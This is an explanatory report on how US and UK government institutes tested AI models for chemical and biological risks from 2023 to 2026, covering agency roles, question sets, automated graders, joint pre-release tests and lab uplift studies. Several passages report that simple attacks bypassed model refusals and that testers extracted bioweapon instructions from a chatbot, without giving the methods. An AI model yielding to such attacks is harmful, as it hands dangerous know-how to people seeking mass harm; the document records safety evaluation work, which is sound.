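The memorandum explains the division only briefly, saying that agencies should do classified testing in their areas of expertise. Its instructions on nuclear risk suggest a fuller reason. Energy's nuclear tests could use classified information about threats and "restricted data", the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons, so they required secure facilities and legal arrangements for moving companies' models there. Because Energy already oversaw the country's nuclear weapons through its National Nuclear Security Administration, giving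 the job to a civilian standards agency would have meant duplicating these facilities and arrangements.

Unclassified testing made more sense for chemistry and biology, because much of the relevant science is public. It was probably also easier to ask companies to share unreleased models with a civilian body that had no power over them than with an intelligence agency. This argument does not appear in the memorandum, but the industry's response is consistent with it. The technology trade association ITI praised the institute's prominent role, according to *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024).

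Information about attackers was more likely to be secret, and no single department got the job of using it. Under the memorandum, Homeland Security was to help write the roadmap, supply information about threats, judge whether proposed classified tests were feasible, and help interpret the results. This role is narrower than the one described by Parrish and colleagues, who say Homeland Security was responsible for chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department would provide the facilities for a pilot project.

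Classified chem-bio testing was also on a slower schedule. The NSA and the Department of Energy had 120 days to develop tests for cyber and nuclear risks, whereas the agencies responsible for chemistry and biology had 210 days to produce a plan. One likely reason is that the United States has renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so secret government research into how AI might help make them could easily look like a weapons programme. The memorandum required the plan to include safeguards against others mistaking the tests for "offensive capability development". Testing AI for nuclear risks does not raise this problem in the same way, because the country openly keeps nuclear weapons.

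This division left the institute to deal with the developers, while other agencies held much of the information needed to estimate risk from a test score. To limit this problem, Biden required agencies to share the results of their own AI safety tests with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. From November 2024 the institute also chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, which brought these agencies together.

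### The deadlines under Trump

Most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after Biden left office, as *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (McKenzie, 2024) noted the day after Biden signed it. All of those in section 3.3 did, the earliest a month into Donald Trump's second term. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office in January 2025 but left the memorandum formally in force until June 2026, by which time every date in the table had passed.

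The agencies may still not have carried out the memo's instructions. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, Shaw (2025) noted that Trump could tell agencies to stop or change their work before issuing any formal document. He also thought that most of the testing provisions might survive, because they placed no obligations on companies and served national security.

The institute had started on its own tasks before the change of president. The news site MeriTalk described it as "ahead of the curve" when Biden signed the memorandum, because it already had its testing agreements and draft guidance. By December 2024 it had published joint tests with the UK institute of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In January 2025 it issued a second draft of the misuse guidance, with more on chemical and biological risks. NIST's work on measuring uplift, which was part of the task set out in the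 guidance clause, was still at the draft stage in November 2026.

The other tasks are harder to trace. The roadmap for classified testing was to go to the national security adviser, and the institute's annual reports and the Energy Department's nuclear assessments were to go to the president through the same adviser. Biden did not require agencies to publish any of these documents, so the lack of a public copy would not show that an agency had missed its deadline.

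Trump replaced the memorandum with one about the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced models faster and to ensure the models are reliable and controllable. Its public text does not mention chemical or biological weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. The memorandum is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

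The institute's chem-bio work continued after the memorandum lapsed because Commerce had included biosecurity and chemical weapons in the institute's new mandate of June 2025. A separate executive order of June 2026 asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. The order also told agencies to develop benchmarks for cyber capabilities. By 2026, presidential orders focused more on cyber security than on biology.

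### Comparing the two routes

The UK institute chose chemical and biological testing from a wider set of options and later published its criteria. The president assigned the same subject to the US institute, which gave the task more formal authority, but the presidential documents name biological and chemical weapons as dangers without explaining why they should come before other risks.

The difference between the two institutes was smaller in practice than on paper. The US institute asked for advice on chemical and biological models 20 days before Biden's memorandum assigned it tests for chemical weapons. The memorandum had been in preparation for a year, so the institute may have known what was coming, but it may also have been following its own interests. The memorandum also let it add other risks. The UK institute's choice was not entirely free either, because ministers had set the taskforce's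 remit.

Both governments probably drew on the same small group of researchers and companies, rather than one taking its list from the other. Biden's order came after Hogarth's first progress report but before the UK institute announced its two misuse workstreams. The two institutes then worked closely together, and Christiano had advised the UK institute before joining the US one.

The US institute could call on other departments because the president had told them to cooperate, whereas its British counterpart relied on partnerships and on the security officials on its advisory board. But a presidential memorandum cannot appropriate money, so the US institute took on its new duties without a larger budget from Congress. Its instructions were also easy to cancel. Trump withdrew both of Biden's documents within 18 months, and chem-bio testing remained part of the institute's job only because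 his Commerce Department chose to keep it.

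## The first government tests and their results, 2024

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its first figure on biology in February 2024, while the US institute was still appointing its leadership. British staff tested language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over the two years, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The institute gave no human score for comparison, so readers could not tell whether 60% was good.

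In the same document, the institute compared models with web search across several kinds of misuse. Models and search engines often gave users broadly the same information, though the models were sometimes faster. In some uses, a model could also coach the user or troubleshoot, which might help the user more than search would. But the models were frequently wrong, and the institute thought these errors could leave a novice less capable than before.

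### Five models and 600 questions

The first detailed results followed on 20 May, in UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The institute tested five publicly available large language models and sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model. The report identifies the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so outsiders cannot compare these results with later tests of named products.

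For chemistry and biology, the institute used more than 600 questions that experts had written and that it kept private, which makes it unlikely that a model had met them in training. They fell into four groups:

- Basic biology, with answers that are common in textbooks and online
- Advanced biology, which requires knowledge from particular papers or from laboratory experience
- Advanced chemistry, which requires the same kind of knowledge in chemistry
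- Automating biology, which covers how to automate laboratory work or outsource it, and requires a detailed understanding of laboratory robots and remotely operated laboratories

The writers tried to imitate questions a user might ask when seeking help with scientific work. Some questions imitated a novice and contained a misconception that the model had to detect to answer correctly. Others imitated an expert in a hurry and used jargon and niche topics. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list of options.

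The human experts had PhDs or relevant work experience in chemistry or biology. They knew the format of the questions, could search the web, and had up to an hour for each question. This is a generous baseline for such tests, since many people could find a textbook answer in far less time.

Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The Yellow model gave partly complete answers more often than the experts did, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). The Green model did slightly worse than the experts (p < 0.05), but the evidence for this is weak. Comparing five models with the same experts gives up to a one-in-four chance of at least one such result, even if all five models are as good as the experts.

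Basic biology was the easiest group, and performance within each group varied by topic. On advanced biology questions that asked for ideas, Purple beat the experts by combining very specific knowledge with creative suggestions for experiments. But models sometimes invented function names when asked to write code for laboratory robots.

The institute also tested the safeguards of four of the five models. It asked harmful questions from a public set and a private one, first plainly and then with simple attacks meant to bypass refusals. Without an attack, most models usually refused, though Green complied with up to 28% of the private questions. With the attacks, all four complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

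The institute applied the same attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy. It did not grade the harmful answers for accuracy because those questions had no answer key that it could report. The result suggests that in 2024 the safeguards on a released model did not reliably stop a determined user from getting its knowledge.

### The automated grader

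The institute asked five models several hundred open-ended questions, five times each. This produced many thousands of answers, too many for experts to grade by hand, so the institute had another language model grade each one as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Staff adjusted this grader until it agreed more closely with human experts, then checked it on answers they had held back.

Less than 1% of the time, the grader marked one of those answers correct when humans had marked it incorrect. This error would matter most if it were common, because it would make a model look more knowledgeable than it was. But the figure does not cover partly correct answers that the grader marked fully correct, or fully correct answers that it marked down.

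The grader agreed less well with humans about what counted as partly correct. The institute reported the overall agreement as Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for the fact that two graders will sometimes agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The institute found a kappa of 0.52 between the grader and humans, compared with 0.8 between two humans.

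As a hypothetical example, if two graders each called 50% of the answers correct, 30% partly correct and 20% incorrect, they would agree on 38% of the answers by chance ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$). The kappa of 0.52 between the automated grader and humans would then mean that they agreed on about 70% of the answers, while the kappa of 0.8 between humans would mean about 88%. The automated grader would therefore disagree with humans more than twice as often as humans disagreed with one another.

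The May finding that Yellow did worse than the experts depends on how often its answers were only partly complete, which the grader judged least reliably. The broader finding that most models gave many correct answers is less affected by this weakness.

The institute said it had improved the grader since the exercise. Later in 2024, *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by two of its staff, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, reported agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished sets of questions. These figures are encouraging but not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they use a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which can treat a disagreement between "correct" and "partly correct" as smaller than one between "correct" and "incorrect".

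Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also described how the institute checked its graders for bias. A grader that makes mistakes can still support a fair comparison between models and people if it makes the same mistakes about both. The institute compared how often the grader and human experts gave full marks to answers from each source, and had found no sign that a grader favoured its own output. When a much stronger model or an unfamiliar family of models arrived, experts typically marked 50 of its answers for each set of questions to see whether the grader still worked.

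### Two or three experts to a question

The comparison with experts relies on a small number of people, a problem that better grading cannot fix. Two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question in advanced chemistry and in automating biology. In advanced biology, 11 experts each answered some of the questions.

Suppose the same three chemists answered every question in a group, and the scores of qualified chemists typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points. Their average score would have a standard error of $10/\sqrt{3}$, or nearly 6 points. Adding questions would not reduce this error, because it comes from the choice of people. A model could then appear 10 points better or worse than "experts" just because of which three chemists the institute had recruited.

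A PhD in biology also covers only part of the field. Many of the advanced questions depended on particular papers, and a virologist with an hour and a search engine may still struggle with a question about plant genetics. A model with some knowledge of every area can match a panel like this without matching the best specialist on any one question.

Human test-takers may not always try their hardest, either. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when testers paid a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, some participants typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen did not say whether this had happened in the May exercise. If it had, the expert baseline would be too low and the models would look better by comparison.

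On these questions, the institute found no clear difference between most of the models and a small panel of qualified people. That is a narrower claim than the institute's summary that several models could give answers on a par with PhD-level experts.

### Three tiers of testing

All five models in the May exercise were already public. Testing a model before its release is harder because the developer usually wants to launch it soon. On 24 October 2024 the AI Security Institute published a plan that divides testing into three tiers and starts with the tests that need the fewest resources.

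| Tier | Work | Time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting | Used first, to find possible concerns quickly |
| 2. Standard | Manual work to draw out the model's abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | Tier 1 suggests a relevant increase over the previous best models |
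| 3. Elevated | Full expert red teaming and possibly human uplift studies | Several weeks | A large jump in ability, or worrying results in Tier 2 |

Whether a model advances to Tier 2 depends on how it compares with earlier models. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts' time, but a model that only equals its predecessor might not get past Tier 1, even if the predecessor was already very capable. A series of small improvements could also pass without a closer look. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would remedy this, and the AI Security Institute said it had begun to define some. It wanted to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing them.

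To save time during testing, the institute's staff wrote and approved the experiments, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they received access to a model. This amounts to what scientists call preregistration, and it also prevents testers from quietly choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result.

The institute needed the developers' help with other problems. It wanted a version of each model without its trained refusals, so that testers could measure the model's knowledge without first breaking its safeguards. It also wanted technical discussions with each company's own testers and a promise that the company would not log the institute's questions. Another option was to do most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one the company meant to release, but nobody had yet established how similar the two had to be.

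### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two governments had signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) says that under the memorandum the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, share information, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described the same plans to the UK Parliament (2024) two weeks later.

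The first joint tests went beyond that promise, because the institutes tested both models before release. The developers saw the results before launch, but the institutes published them only afterwards. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the findings were published on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the findings followed on 18 December.

In the joint tests, each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and helped interpret each other's findings. Only the US institute published its biology results. The UK institute said for both models that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and gave no reason. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out the omission on the day the Sonnet results appeared. Withholding the findings was consistent with the UK institute's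 statement in February that it would publish only a selection of its results and hold back sensitive ones, but it left outsiders unable to tell whether the findings were reassuring.

The US institute tested Sonnet on LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It used five of the eight categories, which contained 1,166 questions. LAB-Bench's creators had already collected scores from PhD-level biologists, so the institute had an expert baseline. It used the same five categories for o1, according to a report published a month later (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

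The institutes published the biology scores as bar charts and described them in words, without printing exact percentages. These were the results at the end of 2024, compared with the human experts:

| Subject of the questions | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences, with software tools | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| Planning molecular cloning, with software tools | 33 | Significantly weaker | Weaker on a single attempt |
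| Understanding and correcting laboratory protocols | 108 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Reading figures in research papers | 181 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Reading tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

The small number of cloning questions makes that row much less certain than the first. For a model that gets half the answers right, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points with 33 questions and about 4 points with 600.

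In one category, questions about sequences, access to tools mattered more than the choice of model. The human experts had used software for the questions on sequences and cloning, so the US institute gave the models a programming environment with standard biology packages. Both models improved markedly on sequences, and Sonnet overtook the experts only with the tools. On cloning, the tools made little or no difference. An older style of test that requires the model to answer from memory would not have shown Sonnet's best result.

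o1 also did better with more attempts, matching the human baseline on the cloning questions when the testers asked each one 20 times and took its most frequent answer. They did not repeat this for the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. In both exercises, the institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert's time would have cost, and they warned that users with bigger budgets might get better results from the models.

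The testers also checked whether the multiple-choice format had inflated the models' scores, since a model can sometimes eliminate the wrong options without knowing the right answer. When testing o1, they rewrote 200 of the sequence questions to require an answer without listing any options. Scores for o1 and the comparison models fell on four of the five types of question. Some of the drop came from strict marking, as many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379.

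The US institute also had to adjust the human baseline to make the scores comparable, because the biologists had been free to skip questions while it forced the models to choose an answer. It credited the biologists with a random guess on each question they had skipped. This probably understates their scores a little, since an expert who is unsure can often do better than a random guess.

In May, the UK institute had found that several older models were about level with experts, but by the end of the year two newer models were behind experts in most categories of the American test. The most likely explanation is that the tests measured different things. The British questions mainly tested knowledge that the models could recall but the experts had to look up. Much of LAB-Bench involves working through a procedure or reading a chart, which models in 2024 did less well. A claim that a model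 had reached expert level in biology was therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that Sonnet performed about as well as already available models on most of the questions, and in December its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reached a similar conclusion about o1. Comparing a new model with existing ones is arguably more useful for deciding whether to release it than comparing it with experts, because an attacker who could already use an equally good model would gain little from the new one. However, the institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and they said a better-adjusted version might score higher.

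Readers drew different conclusions from the same scores. The US institute stressed that Sonnet performed significantly below human experts in most instances. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, stressed the results with tools. It said they raised "alarming questions" when combined with the safeguard tests, in which both institutes had repeatedly got round Sonnet's refusals. Both accounts of the scores were accurate, but the questions concerned ordinary laboratory research. The institutes said they had not tested Sonnet's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with clearly risky work, a large omission that weakens the case for either alarm or reassurance.

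### No published chemistry in the joint tests

Of the three sets of results published in 2024, only the May set covered chemistry, with one group of questions and three experts per question. The institutes described their subject as "biological capabilities", and neither joint report has a section on chemistry, though the UK institute may have included chemistry in the work it withheld.

This gap is surprising because both bodies treated chemical and biological risks as a single subject. Timing partly explains it in the American case, since Biden's memorandum, which listed chemical weapons among the subjects for testing, came two days after Anthropic released Sonnet. The US institute had also built its biology test from a public benchmark that included expert scores, and it may not have had an equivalent for chemistry.

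OpenAI's own tests of o1 did cover both chemistry and biology. The company hired chemistry and biosecurity specialists from the firm Signature Science to test whether a version of o1 without its safeguards could help design new chemical or biological threats. OpenAI reported in its *o1 System Card* (2024) that they rated 22 of 34 scenarios as medium risk, 12 as low and none as high. The specialists found that the model could summarise published work effectively but did not help significantly more than existing resources in designing something new and workable. The *o1 System Card* also mentions the institutes' evaluations but leaves out their results.

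A company was publishing conclusions about weapons while the two governments were publishing scores on cloning questions and tables of data, and outsiders could not check the company's conclusion against an official one.

### Whether question-answering says anything about attacks

The main objection to the 2024 results is that they came mostly from question-and-answer tests, which do not directly measure how much a model would help someone carry out an attack. The institutes largely conceded this point. In May, UK AISI said its tests focused on retrieving knowledge and that models might behave differently with real users. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote that a full assessment would always combine question sets with longer tasks or randomised trials. For o1, the US institute said it remained uncertain how the model's biological abilities translated into real-world risk, because it had no data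 from laboratory uplift studies and too few good tests.

The objection refutes the claim that the May results prove models had made an attack more likely, but it does not make the tests useless. The American testers thought multiple-choice questions were informative mainly when a model did much worse than trained experts, since a model that lacks basic knowledge is unlikely to be a good guide. Once a model matches the experts, the same questions are of very little use for predicting what would happen in a laboratory. By this reasoning, the UK institute's questions had lost much of their value as a screen by the time it published its first results from them.

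The same weakness makes reassuring results hard to trust. In October 2024 the blog Planned Obsolescence argued that OpenAI's tests did not clearly support its conclusion that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The blog noted that OpenAI had itself found the model significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack.

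In May the UK institute announced that it was trying to assess the real risk more closely by developing longer tasks in scientific planning, running randomised studies of human uplift, and arranging for government experts to test the most dangerous abilities directly. By the end of the year it had published a method for the longer tasks.

### Marking a plan instead of an answer

UK AISI published the method on 3 December 2024 in *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink. The automated test was meant to come closer to a human uplift study at a fraction of the cost. The model gets a broad goal and has to write step-by-step instructions for a person to follow. A good answer takes more than 3,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), about ten times the length of a typical answer in a question set. Pencharz and colleagues expected that an expert would need several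 hours to write a perfect answer.

Their published example was the harmless task of planning how to genetically engineer petunias to resist a pesticide without letting pollen spread the change to other plants. The model could work from memory, search the web, or read papers that experts had chosen. In some runs it could also revise its plan, either after standard follow-up questions or after criticism from a second copy of itself.

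A language model then graded the plan from 0 to 10, using criteria written by specialists. To reach a given score, the plan had to meet every requirement for that score and every lower one, and the grader stopped at the first failure. A score of 5 or more meant the plan was "feasible", with no essential component missing. Because one early mistake could hide the quality of everything after it, the grader also awarded separate points for each useful element. It graded each plan ten times, and the institute used the median score.

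OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with 86% of its plans rated feasible, followed by the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 61%. Access to the chosen papers improved Sonnet's results considerably but made little difference to o1-preview's.

Human experts checked a small sample of the plans that the automated grader had called feasible, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the grader had accepted a general description of a component where the marking criteria required a specific name. If every lowered score had fallen below 5, and the sample was representative, the share of feasible plans from o1-preview would have been about a quarter at most. Pencharz and colleagues did not say how many fell that far, and the institute normally checked only five plans per task, so the true share is very uncertain.

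The grader performed worse than the one used in May, which had rarely accepted a wrong answer. Longer tasks resemble real use more closely, but specialists writing the criteria have to anticipate all the ways a plan can succeed or fail. The grader could penalise a valid approach missing from its list, and it sometimes credited a plan with information the plan did not contain. Most of the work of fixing the criteria for one task could not be reused for the next, so the institute had built only a handful of tasks by December.

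The published example also lacked an expert baseline, so a reader could not tell whether a human specialist would have scored 10 or 6. The institute later added comparisons with PhD-level experts on similar tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A more serious limitation is that the tasks involve only written work. Pencharz and colleagues thought a major obstacle for anyone in a laboratory would be working out why an experiment had failed, and a single written plan does not test whether a model can help with that. They considered their tasks a reasonable stand-in for studies in which volunteers submit a written plan or code, but did not know whether the tasks predicted success in the laboratory.

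Only studies with people could settle that. Pencharz and colleagues wrote that the institute had already run several human uplift studies, but they gave no results. They hoped to take the wording of future tasks from questions that volunteers had asked a model in those studies. They also hoped to adjust the tasks until a model's score closely tracked how much it helped people.

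## What national laboratories and defence agencies contribute

By the end of 2024 both institutes could measure a model's knowledge of ordinary laboratory biology. To judge whether that knowledge would help someone make a weapon, they needed information, people and buildings that AI research teams usually lack. Weapons laboratories, defence ministries and intelligence agencies had most of these.

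### What an AI institute lacks

Much of the missing information concerns attackers. Suppose intelligence agencies know that several groups have tried to make a weapon and failed at the same step. A model that helps with that step is far more worrying than one that helps with steps the groups have already mastered. Without this information, testers have to guess which of a model's abilities are important.

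The institutes also need specialists who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only looks dangerous. In May 2026 The Star described four AI experts at the UK institute who used thousands of automated prompts to make a chatbot give instructions for a biological weapon. An AI expert can see that the model has stopped refusing, but a microbiologist has to judge whether the instructions would work, because a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one.

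When testers put questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can in principle read them, which is why the UK institute wanted companies to promise not to log its questions. If the testers instead run a copy of the model inside a secure facility, they can ask questions based on secret information without relying on such a promise. But they then have to protect the copy, which may be very valuable to a rival company or a foreign government.

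Finally, a study of hands-on skill needs a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical materials. It also needs trained staff to watch the volunteers and an ethics committee to approve the experiment.

Companies had similar gaps. The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office examined the problem in a 24-page report that Biden had requested in his 2023 executive order. The office finished it in April 2024 and published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. It found that AI developers had set up their own tests and red teams but took varied approaches, as Digital Policy Alert summarises. The office also warned of "inconsistent access to relevant CBRN expertise", a phrase quoted in Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

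"They all want to do a good job," Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said of the companies in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. "They're not quite sure exactly how to do that job."

The office recommended training model testers about specific high-risk materials, provided the testers passed background checks or obtained security clearances. It also called for standard questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", and common rules across federal agencies on what to classify. Both governments have mostly brought the models, or their answers, to people who already have weapons knowledge, rather than teaching it to testers.

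### Britain's partners, from contractors to the defence laboratory

The UK institute began by using outside contractors. By the end of October 2023 its predecessor had 11 partner organisations, most of which worked on subjects other than chemistry and biology. ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety worked on the behaviour and control of advanced AI, Trail of Bits on cyber security, and the Collective Intelligence Project on social effects. Advai looked for weaknesses in AI systems, and OpenMined built software for sharing access to data and models.

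The remaining three were RAND, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific. The Frontier AI Taskforce said in September that it would be "engaging with" Jeff Alstott, Christopher Mouton and their team at RAND on risks just beyond the current frontier. The statement did not mention biology, but the work probably included it, because Mouton was lead author on a RAND study of AI in large-scale biological attacks.

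IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) describes clearer tasks for the other two. Faculty, an applied AI company that had worked for the health service and the Home Office, was to find out how far a language model could help a novice who intended harm. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience in biodefence, was to study how far language models could drive rapid progress in the life sciences. The Taskforce had therefore already separated help for novices from help with advanced science, and it gave the novice question to a company that specialised in AI rather than biology.

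The government meant to use the findings in discussions at the Bletchley summit. The Frontier AI Taskforce also planned ten-minute demonstrations there on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Officials therefore expected quick results, but the announcements include no findings from the three contractors.

| Partner | Announced | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
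| RAND | September 2023 | Help to assess risks just beyond the frontier | Announcement only |
| Faculty | October 2023 | Measure how far a model helps a novice with harmful aims | Announcement only |
| Gryphon Scientific | October 2023 | Assess how far models could speed up the life sciences | Announcement only |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | February 2025 | Help to assess the risks of frontier AI | Announcement and a general statement of cooperation |

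The institute also partners with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Dstl's Porton Down site is Britain's main centre for research on defence against chemical and biological weapons, so it has specialists and laboratories that the institute would otherwise have to hire and build. The partnership was part of the institute's relaunch under its new name, which the UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treated the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI.

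Ministers did not say what Dstl would test, or whether the arrangement covered chemistry and biology. The UK government's later *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes "defence science agencies" as working closely with the institute to monitor developments, address cyber threats and build resilience. This is evidence that cooperation continued, but the factsheet does not identify any chem-bio test to which Dstl contributed.

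The AI Security Institute now employs many specialists of the kind it once had to borrow. Its summer 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, describes a team that includes virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts and long-standing specialists in chemical and biological policy. The Star reports that the staff also include former weapons inspectors and people from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, was previously a senior AI officer at GCHQ.

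The advertisement also shows that the institute still needs outside partners. The new researcher would use "external wet-lab collaborations" where appropriate to check whether designs that look good on a computer work in practice. The institute did not name its partners. The researcher must pass Developed Vetting, a thorough security check that normally requires about ten years' residence in Britain. Experience at Dstl, the Ministry of Defence or the UK Health Security Agency would be an advantage. The team expected to work more closely with the security services over the following year.

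Another organisation may eventually supply laboratory expertise. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an independent non-profit in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing, model access and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the announcement as carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Its first projects will be to detect biological threats early and develop vaccines and treatments faster, so it is mainly a way of using AI for biological defence. It will depend heavily on the two companies, whose models the UK institute tests.

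### The TRAINS Taskforce

The American arrangement is more formal. On 20 November 2024 the US institute set up Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or the TRAINS Taskforce, to carry out the division of labour in Biden's memorandum. The institute chairs it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were:

- The Department of Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
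- The Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency and the office that leads the department's work on digital technology and AI
- The Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber security agency, CISA
- The National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency of the health department

The Department of Energy (2024) named the ten laboratories in its copy of the announcement: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia design the country's nuclear weapons and routinely handle secret work. All three also employ biologists and chemists, which makes them suitable for tests that require both security clearance and scientific expertise.

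Members agreed to lend expertise and equipment, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Chemical and biological security were part of a broad programme that also included nuclear security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST named CISA but not the Homeland Security office that had written the weapons report, although it used the word "including", so its list may have been incomplete.

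The number of member laboratories is a poor guide to how much chemical and biological expertise reached the tests, because members do not always send weapons specialists. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). A psychologist is useful in designing studies of how people use a model, and the two may well have consulted the laboratory's biologists.

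The Taskforce began two months before a change of government. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about whether the institute would survive, because Trump intended to repeal Biden's executive order. Both the institute and the Taskforce survived. The launch announcement listed experts from six departments and agencies, counting the NSA separately, and by May 2026 NIST put that number at more than ten.

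NIST has described the Taskforce's purpose and growth without naming a benchmark, risk assessment or red-teaming exercise it has finished. The most specific evidence of what the Taskforce has completed comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, which reports that the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the institute's agreements with them allowed testing in classified settings.

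NIST also said that evaluators from across government "may participate" in the tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The Taskforce therefore contributes to the institute's testing, but the 40 evaluations do not measure what the Taskforce has produced. They belong to the institute, and NIST did not say how many covered chemistry or biology or how many involved another agency.

The system also depends on a few people who can leave. Steph Guerra, a biologist, said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she had built up the government's capacity at NIST to test models for national security risks. By October 2026 she was working on AI and biology at RAND. Policymakers can still draw on her knowledge, but she is no longer at the institute to apply it to unreleased models.

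The White House also lost expertise. It had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Biden's term and at times under Trump had nobody working only on biosecurity, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which relayed an August 2026 Washington Post story. The small group there now includes a part-time RAND employee, two CIA employees and an Air Force physician. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats. Such companies may have useful evidence, but officials need their own experts to question it.

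### Los Alamos and OpenAI

In July 2024, while the US institute was still negotiating its first agreements with developers, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced an experiment that the institutes could not easily have run themselves. OpenAI (2024) said that experts and novices would carry out safe laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, a model that could see through a camera and talk. A novice could show the model a piece of equipment instead of describing it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) linked the project to the role that Biden's 2023 order gave the Energy Department's laboratories in evaluating models.

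The published experiment was smaller and used a different model. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and five to use the internet plus OpenAI's o1. Everyone received the same equipment and a harmless three-day task of making laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, a protein the body converts into insulin. Anyone who failed could try again.

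| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all steps on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all steps within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

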